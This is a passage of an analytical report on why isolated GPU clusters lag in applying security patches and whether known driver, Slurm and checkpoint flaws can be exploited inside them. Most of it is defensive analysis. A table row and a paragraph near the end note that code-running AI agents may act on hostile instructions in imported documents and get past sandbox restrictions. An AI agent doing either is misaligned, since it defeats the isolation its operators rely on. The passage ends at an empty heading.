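| Dodson and colleagues | Internet scans of recognizable devices | Any firmware update over up to four years | No |
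| CyberX | Captured traffic | Age of software; internet connections | Yes |
| Armis | Device tracking | Share unpatched on a date | Yes |
| SynSaber | Advisory count | Flaws without a fix | Yes |
| Kaspersky | Survey | Patching frequency | Yes |
| TXOne Networks | Survey | Frequency and coverage | Yes |
| Christopher, for SANS | Survey | Incidents; recovery time | Sells training; has vendor sponsors |

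Armis benefits if readers believe that most devices are unpatched, and TXOne benefits if they believe that patching alone can't work. But commercial interest probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because university researchers with nothing to sell found equally low update rates for PLCs.

In every study that observed devices, many remained unpatched long after a fix appeared. The share depends heavily on the type of equipment, so a single figure for industrial patch lag would hide large differences. After months or years, nearly all PLCs and probably most building controllers were still unpatched. Engineering workstations seem to do better, since Armis found that only 16% had an old flaw with a working attack, but that figure excludes old flaws without one.

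Managers report more patching than researchers observe. In Kaspersky's survey, 78% of organizations patch at least every few months, yet Armis found 97% of affected controllers unpatched after nearly 17 months. Both can be true if organizations regularly patch mainly Windows servers and workstations and don't update controllers after installation. TXOne's coverage figures and Christopher's finding of weaker vulnerability management among controllers fit this explanation. Kaspersky asked each organization for only one patching frequency, so its survey can't show how much of the gap this explains. Researchers could settle much of the question by surveying organizations about servers, workstations and controllers separately, and requesting the date one named patch was installed on each.

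## Whether isolation itself delays patching in GPU clusters

The case for expecting late patches in isolated GPU clusters has three premises:

1. Isolated networks patch late.
2. They patch late because they are isolated.
3. GPU clusters behind the same kind of barrier will be late for the same reason.

Obsolete Windows was common at industrial plants with no detected internet connection, which is some evidence that isolated networks are patched late. But controllers on the internet hardly ever got new firmware either, so the delay may have little to do with isolation.

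Isolation accounts only for the difference in patch lag between an isolated cluster and an otherwise identical connected one. No one appears to have published that comparison for GPU clusters. It is still possible to identify which update steps isolation slows and to look at how long connected organizations take on the others.

| Step | What sets its length | What isolation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, distributor or server maker prepares a package | Their build and test schedules | Usually nothing |
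| Staff learn of the fix | How often someone reads the bulletins | Little, if someone outside watches for them |
| The files reach the cluster | Import schedule, scanning and approval | Nearly the whole step |
| Staff test the update on one server | Choice of test jobs | A second transfer, if a file is missing |
| The update waits for a maintenance window | Running jobs | Nothing |
| Staff install it on the other servers | Number of servers and type of restart | Nothing |

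Isolation therefore acts mainly on the import.

### How batching turns a barrier into a delay

Scanning and approving one file can take nearly as much work as scanning and approving fifty, so isolated sites have a good reason to save up updates and import them together. Suppose a site collects everything available every T days, then needs L days to check, transfer and test the batch before installing it. A fix that comes out just before collection day waits L days, and one that comes out just after it waits T + L. If fixes come out at random times, they wait half the interval on average before collection:

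mean delay = T/2 + L

maximum delay = T + L

With imports every 90 days and 14 days of handling, the mean is 59 days and the maximum is 104.

The mean delay also determines the backlog. By Little's law, the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. NVIDIA published 33 security bulletins from January to early June 2026, or about 0.21 a day, so a mean delay of 59 days would leave about 12 outstanding on average.

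| Import interval (days) | Handling (days) | Mean delay (days) | Maximum delay (days) | NVIDIA bulletins outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 | About 1 |
| 30 | 14 | 29 | 44 | About 6 |
| 90 | 7 | 52 | 97 | About 11 |
| 90 | 14 | 59 | 104 | About 12 |

Few sites use every NVIDIA product, so most would have a shorter list. NVIDIA published a GPU driver bulletin about every 108 days between July 2025 and September 2026. A cluster with quarterly imports would lack at least one announced driver fix about half the time, and a cluster with monthly imports about a quarter of the time.

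Importing updates more often usually saves more time than handling them faster. Halving the interval from 90 to 45 days cuts the mean delay by 22.5 days, while halving the handling time cuts it by seven. Sites can also lose time by waiting for a bulletin before collecting the fixed driver. If every bulletin came three weeks after the driver, as in May 2026, waiting would add about 21 days to a site's mean delay.

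Connected clusters also batch their updates, because most can't stop jobs whenever a new driver appears. A connected cluster that installs drivers only in a quarterly maintenance window and needs five days to test them would have a mean delay of 45 + 5 = 50 days. An isolated cluster with the same window could time its imports so that the 14 days of handling end as the window opens. Its mean delay would be 59 days, nine of them due to isolation.

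If the two schedules don't line up and the handling ends one day after the window closes, the files sit on the internal server for another 89 days and the mean rises to 148 days. The barrier is the same as when the schedules do line up, and the site could recover those 89 days by moving the import date.

Sites can also import an urgent fix separately as soon as it comes out, which removes the T/2 wait and leaves only the handling time. A one-way link makes this easier because nobody has to carry a disk. Long waits for serious fixes therefore result partly from a site's rules about exceptions.

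### The cost of stopping jobs

Besides isolation, the most obvious explanation for late patches is downtime. An industrial plant may have only one controller for a pump, with nothing to take over while it restarts. But servers in a GPU cluster are largely interchangeable, so staff can update a few at a time while the others keep working.

Meta (2024), which runs some of the largest AI training clusters, described how it maintains them. It takes a small group of servers out of production, applies every update that is due, returns them and moves on to the next group, a process it calls a maintenance train. Each train visits all the servers within a guaranteed period, and Meta runs additional emergency trains for urgent fixes. The system has to handle more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and 50 components.

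Meta doesn't say how long the cycle takes, so its account doesn't provide a patch lag for connected clusters to compare with the 59 days. It shows that a fix can wait for a scheduled visit even at a company with excellent network connections. If a train took 60 days to visit every server and picked up new fixes as it went, the average wait would be about 30 days, plus testing time.

Interchangeable servers are less of an advantage for large training jobs. Thousands of servers may work on one job in sync, so stopping any of them interrupts the whole job. If a job uses an entire cluster, updating a tenth of the servers at a time interrupts it ten times per cycle. Updating a quarter at a time interrupts it four times. Updating all of them together interrupts it only once, but the whole cluster is idle during the update. Meta worked with its AI teams to choose group sizes that balance the number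 of interruptions against the number of idle servers. Where possible, it also lets some services avoid being interrupted by updates.

Servers at Meta can briefly run different low-level software during an update. The company keeps the software inside each job consistent, including the CUDA library, and tests the lower layers carefully to make sure the combinations work. A small site may not have the staff for this, but Meta points out that smaller operators can often upgrade a whole cluster, firmware included, in a single maintenance window.

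Most isolated clusters are probably much smaller than Meta's. If one long training run occupies all the servers, the natural time to patch is when it ends, so the length of the run would determine the delay with or without an internet connection. Of the likely causes of late patching, this is the one that GPU clusters and factories have most in common.

GPU operators also have a reason to update that factory owners often lack. Meta tries to keep its software and firmware current because new versions add features or reduce failures. A pump controller that has worked for ten years gains little from new firmware apart from security fixes.

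### Waiting for a certified package

Some organizations can't install a new NVIDIA driver as soon as it comes out because another company has to approve or repackage it first. Dassault Systèmes, for example, makes engineering design software and certifies particular drivers for use with it. On 10 February, it announced that it had certified all workstations with driver 582.16 in response to NVIDIA's January bulletin (Dassault Systèmes, *January 2026*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) dates that driver to 8 January, 33 days earlier. Customers who use only certified drivers had to wait those 33 days even if their machines were connected to the internet.

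The previous summer's fix took about as long. Dassault Systèmes' *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is dated 3 September, 41 days after NVIDIA's bulletin. By then Dassault had accepted the corrected driver as "compatible" with workstations it had certified for earlier versions. Both cases concern workstations and virtual desktops, so these delays may not apply to Linux clusters, but a laboratory that depends on a certified engineering program could have the same problem.

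Even NVIDIA's own cluster software can lag behind its driver releases. The 20 November 2025 release of Base Command Manager, which installs and manages whole clusters, updated its driver package to 580.82.07 (NVIDIA, 2025), a version Linux Compatible (2025) dates to 2 September. A newer driver had been available since 1 October, according to NVIDIA's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* (2025). The newer driver came out a week before the October driver bulletin, so it probably included the October fixes, which the packaged version probably lacked.

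Linux distributors vary even more. RPM Fusion, a community repository for Fedora and Red Hat systems, packaged version 580.159.03, which fixed the May 2026 flaws, on 29 April, one day after NVIDIA released it (changelog in *xorg-x11-drv-nvidia*, 2026). Debian took much longer with a security fix from July 2025. NVIDIA released version 535.261.03 on 17 July, and Debian prepared the package for Debian 12 on 20 December (*nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules 535.261.03-1.debdiff*).

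| Who prepared or approved the driver | Driver version | Days after NVIDIA's release |
|---|---|---|
| RPM Fusion | 580.159.03 | 1 |
| Dassault Systèmes | 582.16 | 33 |
| NVIDIA, for Base Command Manager | 580.82.07 | 79 |
| Debian | 535.261.03 | 156 |

None of these organizations had to get the driver across an air gap. The range is 155 days, more than the 104-day maximum for an isolated site with quarterly imports. The four cases with usable dates are not a representative sample, and they cover only the time until the driver was packaged, not until it was running on a server. Still, a site's choice of supplier could easily affect its patch lag more than whether it disconnects.

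An isolated site that needs certified drivers can save time by importing a new driver during certification and leaving it on the internal package server. When the approval arrives, someone only has to pass on a short notice. If certification takes 33 days and handling takes 14, the driver is ready after 33 days instead of 47.

### Old equipment and missing fixes

Plants often keep controllers for decades, and some manufacturers end support long before the plants replace them. GPU clusters use newer hardware that is supported for more of its useful life. NVIDIA introduced the V100 in 2017 and plans to maintain the last driver branch that supports it until June 2028, by which time many owners will have replaced it. Age is therefore a much weaker cause of delay in GPU clusters, at least for now. A site that kept its H100s for 15 years could eventually have the same problem.

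GPU clusters also depend on fewer vendors than factories do. A factory may need separate firmware for dozens of controller models, each from a different company, while one NVIDIA driver package can serve several generations of GPU on the same version of Linux. The firmware in flash memory is less uniform because server makers package it, so GPU clusters are more like factories in that respect.

Missing fixes explain a good part of the industrial problem. In one set of advisories, vendors had no remedy for about a third of the flaws. GPU drivers lack fixes mainly on expired or short-lived branches, and server owners can usually move to a supported one.

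These differences weaken the inference from factories to GPU clusters. Both face import delays and costly downtime, but obsolete equipment and missing fixes, which can leave a factory controller unpatched for its whole life, matter much less for GPUs.

### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google sells a cloud system for isolated customers, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Racks* describes as racks of servers that can run permanently without a connection to Google or the internet. The system has supported H100 GPUs since August 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.13.3 release notes* (2024). The release notes offer an unusual view of patching for these customers because they give both the release date of each version and the date of its Linux image.

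These are the figures for seven releases between Google Cloud (2025) in November and Google Cloud (2026) in March:

| Version | Released | Date of Linux image | Age of image (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14.10 | 20 November 2025 | 8 October 2025 | 43 |
| 1.13.14 | 22 December 2025 | 3 December 2025 | 19 |
| 1.14.11 | 22 December 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 61 |
| 1.15.2 | 26 January 2026 | 10 December 2025 | 47 |
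| 1.13.15 | 3 February 2026 | 7 January 2026 | 27 |
| 1.14.12 | 20 February 2026 | 17 December 2025 | 65 |
| 1.15.3 | 19 March 2026 | 7 January 2026 | 71 |

The images were 48 days old on average, and customers need more time to bring the release in and install it. Fixes that just missed an image were delayed longer. Google Cloud used an image from 10 December in version 1.15.2, so a Linux fix from the next day would not have shipped until version 1.15.3 on 19 March, 98 days later, unless Google issued a separate repair.

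Isolation alone can't explain the age of the images, because it varied widely among release lines with the same isolation. Google Cloud released version 1.13.15 only 27 days after the date of its image, but took 71 days to release the same image in version 1.15.3. On 22 December, it shipped a 19-day-old image in the 1.13 line and a 61-day-old one in the 1.14 line. These differences must have come from Google's own building, testing and scheduling. The 1.13 line was the oldest of the three and got the freshest images, perhaps because it had fewer new features to test.

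Google also sells a related product that stays connected. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud connected release notes* date the 2026 releases with security fixes to 3 February, 12 May and 12 August, gaps of 98 and 92 days. Google updated the air-gapped 1.15 line more often. After the release of 5 December 2025, the next two came at 52-day intervals. The products differ in hardware and purpose, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that a vendor necessarily patches its isolated customers less often.

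However, the air-gapped product included an older version of Google's software for running Kubernetes on physical servers than the connected product did. In February 2026 the connected product moved to version 1.33.300, while Google Cloud listed version 1.30.1500 for the air-gapped one. Google was still patching the 1.30 line, since the March air-gapped release moved to 1.30.1700, so an older line doesn't by itself mean that fixes are missing.

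That shared software also gets frequent updates. From late August to mid-November 2026, Google Cloud released new versions of its 1.36 line 14 to 43 days apart. A connected customer can download each version the day it comes out, although customers who manage their clusters through Google's online tools wait another 7 to 14 days. Bundling such components into a complete release adds a delay, but the customer gets a set that Google has tested together. A small site that assembles its own updates has to do that testing itself.

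Isolated customers don't always have to wait for the next full release. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.1 hotfixes* lists several smaller repairs, including one for a fault that left virtual machines with GPUs waiting to start after a Kubernetes service restarted. The patch lag for GPU drivers remains unknown. The notes for version 1.15.3 give the Linux image and Kubernetes software versions but not the NVIDIA driver version.

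### Eleven servers behind one barrier

The best public evidence from an isolated GPU site is the inventory in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, which the financial-sector team posted on NVIDIA's forum. The inventory lists the driver on each of the team's 11 air-gapped Dell servers, which contain 55 GPUs in total, so readers can work out which servers lacked the fix for that flaw and for how long.

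GCVE (2026) lists a fixed version for each of the R595, R580 and R535 branches but none for R575. NVIDIA released the R595 and R580 fixes on 28 April 2026. The exact date of the R535 fix is less certain, but OSG told its members on 18 May that updates for all three branches were available.

The post has no date, so its timing has to come from the newest driver in the inventory, 580.173.02. NVIDIA released the earlier 580.167.08 on 15 June, and FreeBSD (2026) was already packaging 580.173.02 on 2 July. The team therefore probably wrote the post after 15 June. Counting only to that day gives the minimum patch lag:

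| Servers and GPUs | Driver | Fix for the branch | Minimum lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 DSS8440 with 8 A100s | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| 1 R750xa with 4 L40Ss | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| 1 XE9680 with 8 H100s | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| 3 R760s with 1 L4 each | 580.65.06 | 580.159.03 | 48 days |
| 1 R760xa with 4 H100 NVLs | 575.57.08 | None; move to R580 | 48 days, from the R580 fix |
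| 3 DSS8440s with 8 A100s each | 535.261.03 | 535.309.01 | 28 days |
| 1 R750xa with 4 L40Ss | 535.129.03 | 535.309.01 | 28 days |

Twenty of the 55 GPUs (36%) had a driver with the fix. The share of servers was lower, at three of 11 (27%), because two of the patched servers had eight GPUs each. It is unknown how long those three servers went without the fix, because the team may have installed 580.159.03 in early May and moved to 580.173.02 later, or gone straight to the newer driver.

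Batching could easily produce the minimum lags for the other eight servers. A site that imports updates quarterly and takes two weeks to handle them would often be 48 days behind. The team doesn't mention the September driver bulletin. If it wrote before that bulletin came out, the lag on the R580 and R575 servers was at most about 155 days at the time.

Older fixes show a longer delay. NVIDIA's *Version 535.129.03(Linux)/537.70(Windows)* (2023) dates the driver on one L40S server to 31 October 2023. That server lacked the security fix NVIDIA released in version 535.261.03 on 17 July 2025, so its patch lag for that fix was at least 333 days. Batching with 14 days of handling would explain this lag only if the site's imports were at least 319 days apart.

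The inventory rules that out as an explanation for most of the delay. Three other servers at the site ran version 535.261.03, so someone had brought that driver across the barrier. Someone had also brought in 580.173.02, which is newer than the May fix. All 11 servers run Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.8 and have GPUs that work with R580, so the same driver package should work on all of them.

Three of the site's DSS8440 servers with eight A100s each lacked the May fix, though a fourth with the same GPUs had it. One R750xa with four L40Ss also lacked the fix, though another had it. These four unpatched servers contain 28 of the 35 unpatched GPUs. Their hardware, and presumably their isolation, matched that of patched servers, so neither can explain why they were behind.

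Hardware age doesn't explain the pattern any better. The H100 NVL and L4 servers are newer designs than the DSS8440, yet all four lacked the fix. Their drivers date from the summer of 2025. NVIDIA's *Version 575.57.08(Linux)/576.57(Windows)* (2025) gives 3 June for the H100 NVL driver, and readers of GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA beta driver 580.65.06 released for Linux with bug fixes and expanded* (2025) were discussing the L4 driver by 4 August. One plausible explanation is that staff installed whatever driver was current when they set up each server and changed it only when they had a reason.

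The R535 servers are harder to explain. None of the four had the newer R535 driver that NVIDIA (2026) released on 13 January, so although their users may have wanted to stay on a long-term branch, that does not fully explain the old drivers. Other possible causes are different owners, long-running jobs, an application that its supplier had approved only for R535, and separate networks inside the site that each need their own import. The last would be an effect of isolation.

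The 36% comes from one self-selected site and can't serve as an estimate for isolated clusters in general, because a team that had patched every server would have had no reason to ask NVIDIA which ones needed an update. The inventory also can't show what caused the delay, because it gives versions on a single day instead of installation dates, and there is no connected cluster from the same company to compare it with. It does show that a fixed driver can be present inside an isolated cluster while most of the GPUs still run an older one.

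The team could use its own records to measure how much of the delay comes from the barrier. For each driver, it would need the dates when NVIDIA released it, when the files became available inside the cluster, and when each server installed it. Suppose a fix came out on day 0, reached the internal package server on day 40 and started running on day 200. The import would account for 40 days of the delay, and the other 160 would have another cause.

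### Isolation as a reason not to patch

Even when isolation doesn't slow transfers, it can delay patching because staff may decide that an isolated cluster doesn't need the patch. The forum team's question about whether it has to patch at all suggests this may happen. The batching formula omits this effect. Its upper limit of T + L doesn't apply to servers that staff have decided not to patch, where the delay has no limit.

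Connected operators can make the same decision. OSG advised its members to install the May drivers "as soon as operationally feasible", but set no deadline. It asked them to prioritize shared GPU systems, machines with many users and servers that run untrusted work. Both isolated and connected systems can meet these criteria, so an isolated cluster with hundreds of users would take priority over a connected server with one user.

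Isolation can also make teams hesitate longer, because choosing the wrong package could waste a whole import cycle. The forum team wants to know the exact version for each server before it schedules the offline transfer and change control. That is reasonable, but waiting for an answer delays patching further.

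## Whether known flaws can be exploited inside an isolated cluster

A site that leaves an isolated cluster unpatched is assuming that nobody can exploit the flaw there. That assumption is sometimes sound, depending on what the flaw requires, who can run jobs on the cluster, and what staff bring into it. A list of driver versions doesn't provide this information.

### Vulnerable or exploitable

A server is vulnerable if it contains the flawed code. The flaw is exploitable there only if an attacker can also make that code run in a harmful way and has the rights the attack needs. A cluster that trains only on text may have an old, vulnerable copy of nvJPEG in every container, even though none of its jobs decode images. Someone who could start a job just to crash the library would only crash their own job.

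A vendor's "not affected" label can be as misleading as a version number. MITRE's published record for CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free in NVIDIA's Linux driver, includes a Red Hat assessment that marks one product as not affected. The team with 11 air-gapped Dell servers runs Red Hat Enterprise Linux on all of them, and eight lacked the fix. Red Hat was presumably assessing software it ships itself, but administrators usually get this driver from NVIDIA.

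Exploitability can also change while the software stays the same. For example, if the site opens the cluster to another department, a flaw that only two administrators could use becomes usable by 200 people.

### The case for leaving the cluster unpatched

The strongest argument against patching is that an attacker on the internet can't connect to the cluster, that everyone with an account has passed the site's checks, and that many of these users could already copy or damage valuable data without exploiting a flaw. On this view, an intruder who got in anyway would have trouble getting data out, while patching is certain to stop jobs and can introduce new faults.

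Patching also brings files into the isolated cluster, where administrators install them with full rights. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, Alexis Dorais-Joncas of the security company ESET describes how an administrator can download an installer on a compromised computer, copy it to a USB drive and carry the infection from one isolated machine to the next. Updating less often would reduce the opportunities for this to happen.

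US policy supports part of this argument. A June 2026 directive (CISA, 2026) lets federal agencies leave some flaws unpatched until a system's next major upgrade. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows that CVE-2026-24187 would qualify on a server that is unreachable from public networks. But the decision table has no entry for untrusted users who already have accounts.

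Isolation prevents known flaws from being exploited only if no attacker has a network path to them and no untrusted code runs inside the cluster. A well-run isolated cluster can come close to guaranteeing that there is no network path, but this protects it less than it appears to, because most GPU driver flaws can be exploited without one. Many clusters can't guarantee that all the code inside is trustworthy, because their purpose is to run other people's programs.

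Infected updates are a legitimate worry but a weak reason to stop patching. Most sites bring in datasets, models and Python packages much more often than drivers, and those files are less likely to have a vendor's signature that staff can check.

### What isolation does to a CVSS score

NVIDIA encourages customers to turn its base scores into environmental scores, in which a site can replace the published properties of a flaw with those that apply locally. For an isolated cluster, the obvious property to change is the attack vector, which describes how close an attacker has to be to exploit the flaw.

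In CVSS 3.1, the attack vector is one of four numbers in the exploitability subscore:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

For an easy remote attack that needs no login and no help from a user, the exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the attack can fully compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact subscore is 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If only programs on the same server can reach the flaw, the attack vector value drops from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score falls to 8.4.

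Other servers on a cluster's internal network can reach most of its services. For those services, "adjacent" (0.62) describes the attack vector better than "local", and the score is 8.8.

CVE-2026-24187 starts from a different position. In MITRE's record, NVIDIA describes the attack as local and easy, requiring only low privileges and no help from another user. A successful attack has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the scope changes, so the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The three high impacts combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, and the rest follows from the formula for a changed scope:

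Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.01

Impact = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

Score = 1.08 × (2.01 + 6.05) = 8.70, which rounds up to 8.8

The published attack vector is already local, so removing the network does not change the score. The environmental formula uses slightly different constants for flaws of this kind, but the result is also 8.8.

| Who can reach the flaw | Remote flaw that needs no login | CVE-2026-24187 |
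|---|---|---|
| Anyone on a connected network | 9.8 | Not applicable |
| Machines on the cluster's internal network | 8.8 | Not applicable |
| Programs running on the same server | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Isolation can therefore reverse the order of a site's patch list. The remote flaw's base score is a full point higher than the driver flaw's, but the driver flaw ranks first if only local programs can reach the remote one.

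In CVSS, "local" covers anyone who can run code on the server, including a user who logs in from another building over the internal network. The "physical" category, which would lower the score to 7.5, is for attacks in which someone has to touch the hardware. This flaw requires only a running program, so "physical" doesn't apply even if an outsider would have to enter the premises to exploit it.

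A site can also rate how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are to it. Rating all three as low would lower the score of CVE-2026-24187 to 7.1, but an organization that has isolated its cluster would find those ratings hard to justify. Rating them as high wouldn't raise the score, because the impact is already at its maximum.

Scorers also disagree about this flaw. A Tenable page that takes its description from MITRE lists the scope as unchanged and gives a score of 7.8. Both scorings describe a local attack, so isolation makes no difference to either. The same applies to the other flaws in NVIDIA's May 2026 driver bulletin. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists local access as the attack route for all 15.

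CVSS understates what isolation achieves. It measures how easy an attack is and how much damage it does, but not how many people are in a position to try. Disconnecting a server may reduce the potential attackers from everyone on the internet to a few hundred account holders, yet the score of a remote flaw falls by only a point or so. If a flaw still scores 8.8 after the server is disconnected, an attack is just as easy for the people who remain, but not necessarily as likely.

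### How hostile code and data get in

Hostile code can enter an isolated cluster in several ways, and each suits different flaws:

| Route | Flaws that suit it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' jobs | GPU driver; Slurm | An ordinary user gains full control of a server |
| Imported packages | GPU driver, once the package is running | Full control of a server |
| Container images | Container toolkit | The container takes over its host |
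| Model checkpoints and datasets | Training and data-loading software | Code runs with the rights of whoever loaded the file |
| Insiders with some administrative rights | Slurm's accounting service | A limited administrator becomes a full one |
| Maintenance equipment | Management controllers; unpatched network services | Control of servers, or a worm that spreads between them |
| AI agents that run code | Agent sandboxes; GPU driver | The agent gets past its restrictions |

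Exploiting CVE-2026-24187 requires running code on the server with low privileges, which a user's job already does. The user need not be malicious. Someone may have stolen their password, or they may have installed a Python package that contains hostile code. Installing the package is enough to run that code, even without a software flaw. The driver flaw could then turn one user's rights into control of the whole server, including other people's jobs.

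Stack.watch lists eight flaws in the job scheduler Slurm for 3 November 2026 that offer similar opportunities. One is a memory overflow in the process that launches each part of a job, which occurs while that process has root privileges. Others could let a user delete files on a server or write to folders that are normally restricted.

Slurm's developer, SchedMD (2026), told its support customers about these flaws on 19 August and released corrected versions on 2 September, 62 days before the date of the CVE records. Slurm is open source, so during those two months anyone, including a user of an isolated cluster, could compare the old and new code on a computer outside the cluster. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* still lists the Slurm package in Debian 12 as vulnerable to the root-level overflow, although Debian 13 has the fix.

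A flaw in a small supporting program can be equally serious. Many Slurm clusters rely on MUNGE, a service that uses a shared key to confirm who sent a request. SchedMD advised Slurm sites to treat CVE-2026-25506, a flaw in MUNGE, as a way for a local user to become root. Someone who obtained the key could undermine Slurm's security, and administrators can't safely switch to another authentication method while jobs are running.

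CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit that the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2025, could let a hostile container run code on the host as root. Its CVSS severity score is 9.0 out of 10. Isolating the host from the internet does not prevent the attack if the hostile image is brought in on a disk. The flaw matters most where users choose their own images, because people generally expect a container to keep unfamiliar software away from the rest of the server.

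**Checkpoints and datasets.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which researchers load to continue training it or to use it. Some checkpoint formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and software that loads such a file unsafely may run them. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, had several flaws of this type in late 2026. stack.watch listed two on 13 October, both in checkpoint loading. It added three on 17 November, one in checkpoint loading, one in dataset loading and one whose description doesn't specify the kind of file.

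Isolation doesn't necessarily block these flaws, which the site's headlines call "remote code execution", because a remote attacker's file can arrive on a USB drive. vuln.today rates what appears to be one of the October flaws at 7.8, with a local attack vector, and notes that a victim has to open the hostile checkpoint. It concludes that organizations that load only trusted internal checkpoints are not realistically exposed.

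That condition does limit the danger, but few sites meet it. Many teams start from a model somebody else trained, because training one from scratch costs far more. Data-loading software gives attackers another route. DALI, NVIDIA's library for preparing images and other data during training, had a memory flaw in October that could let an attacker run code.

These flaws are most dangerous in combination. Code in a malicious checkpoint runs with the permissions of the researcher who opened it, and could then use CVE-2026-24187 to take control of the server. CVSS scores the two flaws separately, at 7.8 and 8.8. A site that postponed both fixes because each flaw was "local" would have left open a path from a downloaded file to the operating system kernel.

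Slurm's accounting service had inconsistent permission checks that could let an "Operator" become an "Administrator". An insider could use such a flaw to get around a site's limits on what any one employee can do. Visiting engineers may also connect an infected laptop to the management network. Flaws in management controllers are particularly dangerous there because some can be exploited without a login.

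An AI agent that writes and runs code is in much the same position as a user. It may also act on hostile instructions in an imported document. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what agents can do, but several of its 13 flaws from November could let a restricted program get around network rules. Two others involve a shared secret that could open other agents' sandboxes. In an isolated cluster, an agent that escaped these rules still couldn't reach the internet, but it might reach internal servers that its operators meant to keep separate.

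### Malware that has crossed air gaps

The most thorough public study of attacks on isolated machines is by ESET (2021), which compared 17 sets of malware from a 15-year period. It included only malware with a hidden way to carry information between an isolated machine and the attacker. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, and all attacked Windows. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using the covert physical signals that academic researchers have demonstrated.

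None of these tools would have run on a Linux GPU server, but they could have infected a Windows workstation that staff use to collect downloads. An attacker could then have tampered with unsigned files on their way into the cluster.

ESET identifies three ways malicious code first ran on isolated machines: a software flaw started it without any user action, a user opened a decoy document or an altered installer, or someone with access to the machine ran it deliberately. Patching mainly helps against software flaws. It does little to stop a user from opening a malicious file, though it may limit what the malware can do next.

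Flaws were nevertheless common in these attacks. More than three-quarters of the 17 used malicious Windows shortcut files or the autorun feature, either to get in or to spread. The shortcut flaws included CVE-2010-2568 and CVE-2017-8464, according to SecurityWeek. Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading that many of the 17 exploited flaws that already had patches. Up-to-date systems would have forced the attackers to find new flaws or use less efficient methods. Without an exact count, the study can't show how many break-ins patching would have prevented.

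Prompt patching would have closed one of the ways Stuxnet could spread between computers, but it wouldn't have kept Stuxnet out of Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet entered Windows machines there through the shortcut flaw CVE-2010-2568, which Microsoft had not yet patched, and went on to destroy centrifuges. Quarkslab's *How malware authors play with the LNK file format* dates the flaw's discovery to 17 June 2010, and Microsoft released a fix in August. Stuxnet could also spread through a different flaw, which Microsoft had patched in October 2008.

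The August 2018 infection at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, is a better example of the danger of old flaws. Staff connected a new machine to the company's network without first clearing it of viruses. The machine carried a variant of the WannaCry worm, which spread to unpatched Windows computers and stopped production at several factories. Microsoft had released the patch in March 2017, nearly 17 months earlier. TSMC took about three days to recover and initially expected to lose about 3% of its revenue for the quarter.

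The TSMC case shows that a worm can get in with new equipment and then spread without an internet connection. It doesn't show that an air gap failed, because TSMC's network wasn't isolated in the strict sense used here. WannaCry itself wouldn't have spread in a GPU cluster, which runs Linux. But a cluster's servers are often nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

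More recent attacks suggest that the problem persists. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group also used tools capable of attacking isolated systems against a government organization in an EU country.

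These cases are almost certainly incomplete, because ESET normally discovers malware through reports from computers that run its products, and isolated computers don't send reports. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them.

### Have attackers used NVIDIA's flaws?

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* is the usual place to check whether a flaw has been exploited. A September 2025 copy has 1,414 entries, and none lists NVIDIA or SchedMD as the vendor. Slurm flaws would probably have appeared under SchedMD then.

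That copy predates the 2026 flaws, and the evidence on those covers only individual cases. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24187 when the CVE record came out in May. In October, the forecasting system EPSS estimated a 0.19% chance that someone would exploit that flaw within 30 days, lower than its estimates for about 92% of the flaws it covers. For the checkpoint flaw that vuln.today analysed, the site found no public attack code and no entry in CISA's catalogue.

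This is evidence that attackers aren't using NVIDIA's flaws widely, but it is much weaker evidence about a determined attacker inside one isolated cluster. EPSS is trained on detected attacks, mostly on connected networks, and CISA's catalogue has the same limit. Detection can also take a long time. According to Quarkslab, other malware had already used Stuxnet's shortcut flaw in November 2008, 19 months before the flaw was discovered.

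Attackers do exploit flaws in GPU drivers. The catalogue's entries for Arm and Qualcomm include some that were exploited on phones. A phone's GPU driver is an attractive target because nearly any app can send it work, and any GPU job on a shared cluster can likewise send work to NVIDIA's driver.

Attackers who have broken into a server may have had easier options than GPU driver flaws. The catalogue also contains flaws in Linux itself that could give a local user the same control. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that in August 2026 CISA added CVE-2015-3246, an eleven-year-old flaw in a Linux library that only someone with access to the machine can exploit, so attackers evidently do use local flaws after they get in. Patching the GPU driver while leaving an old Linux kernel in place would therefore achieve little.

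### What isolation still prevents

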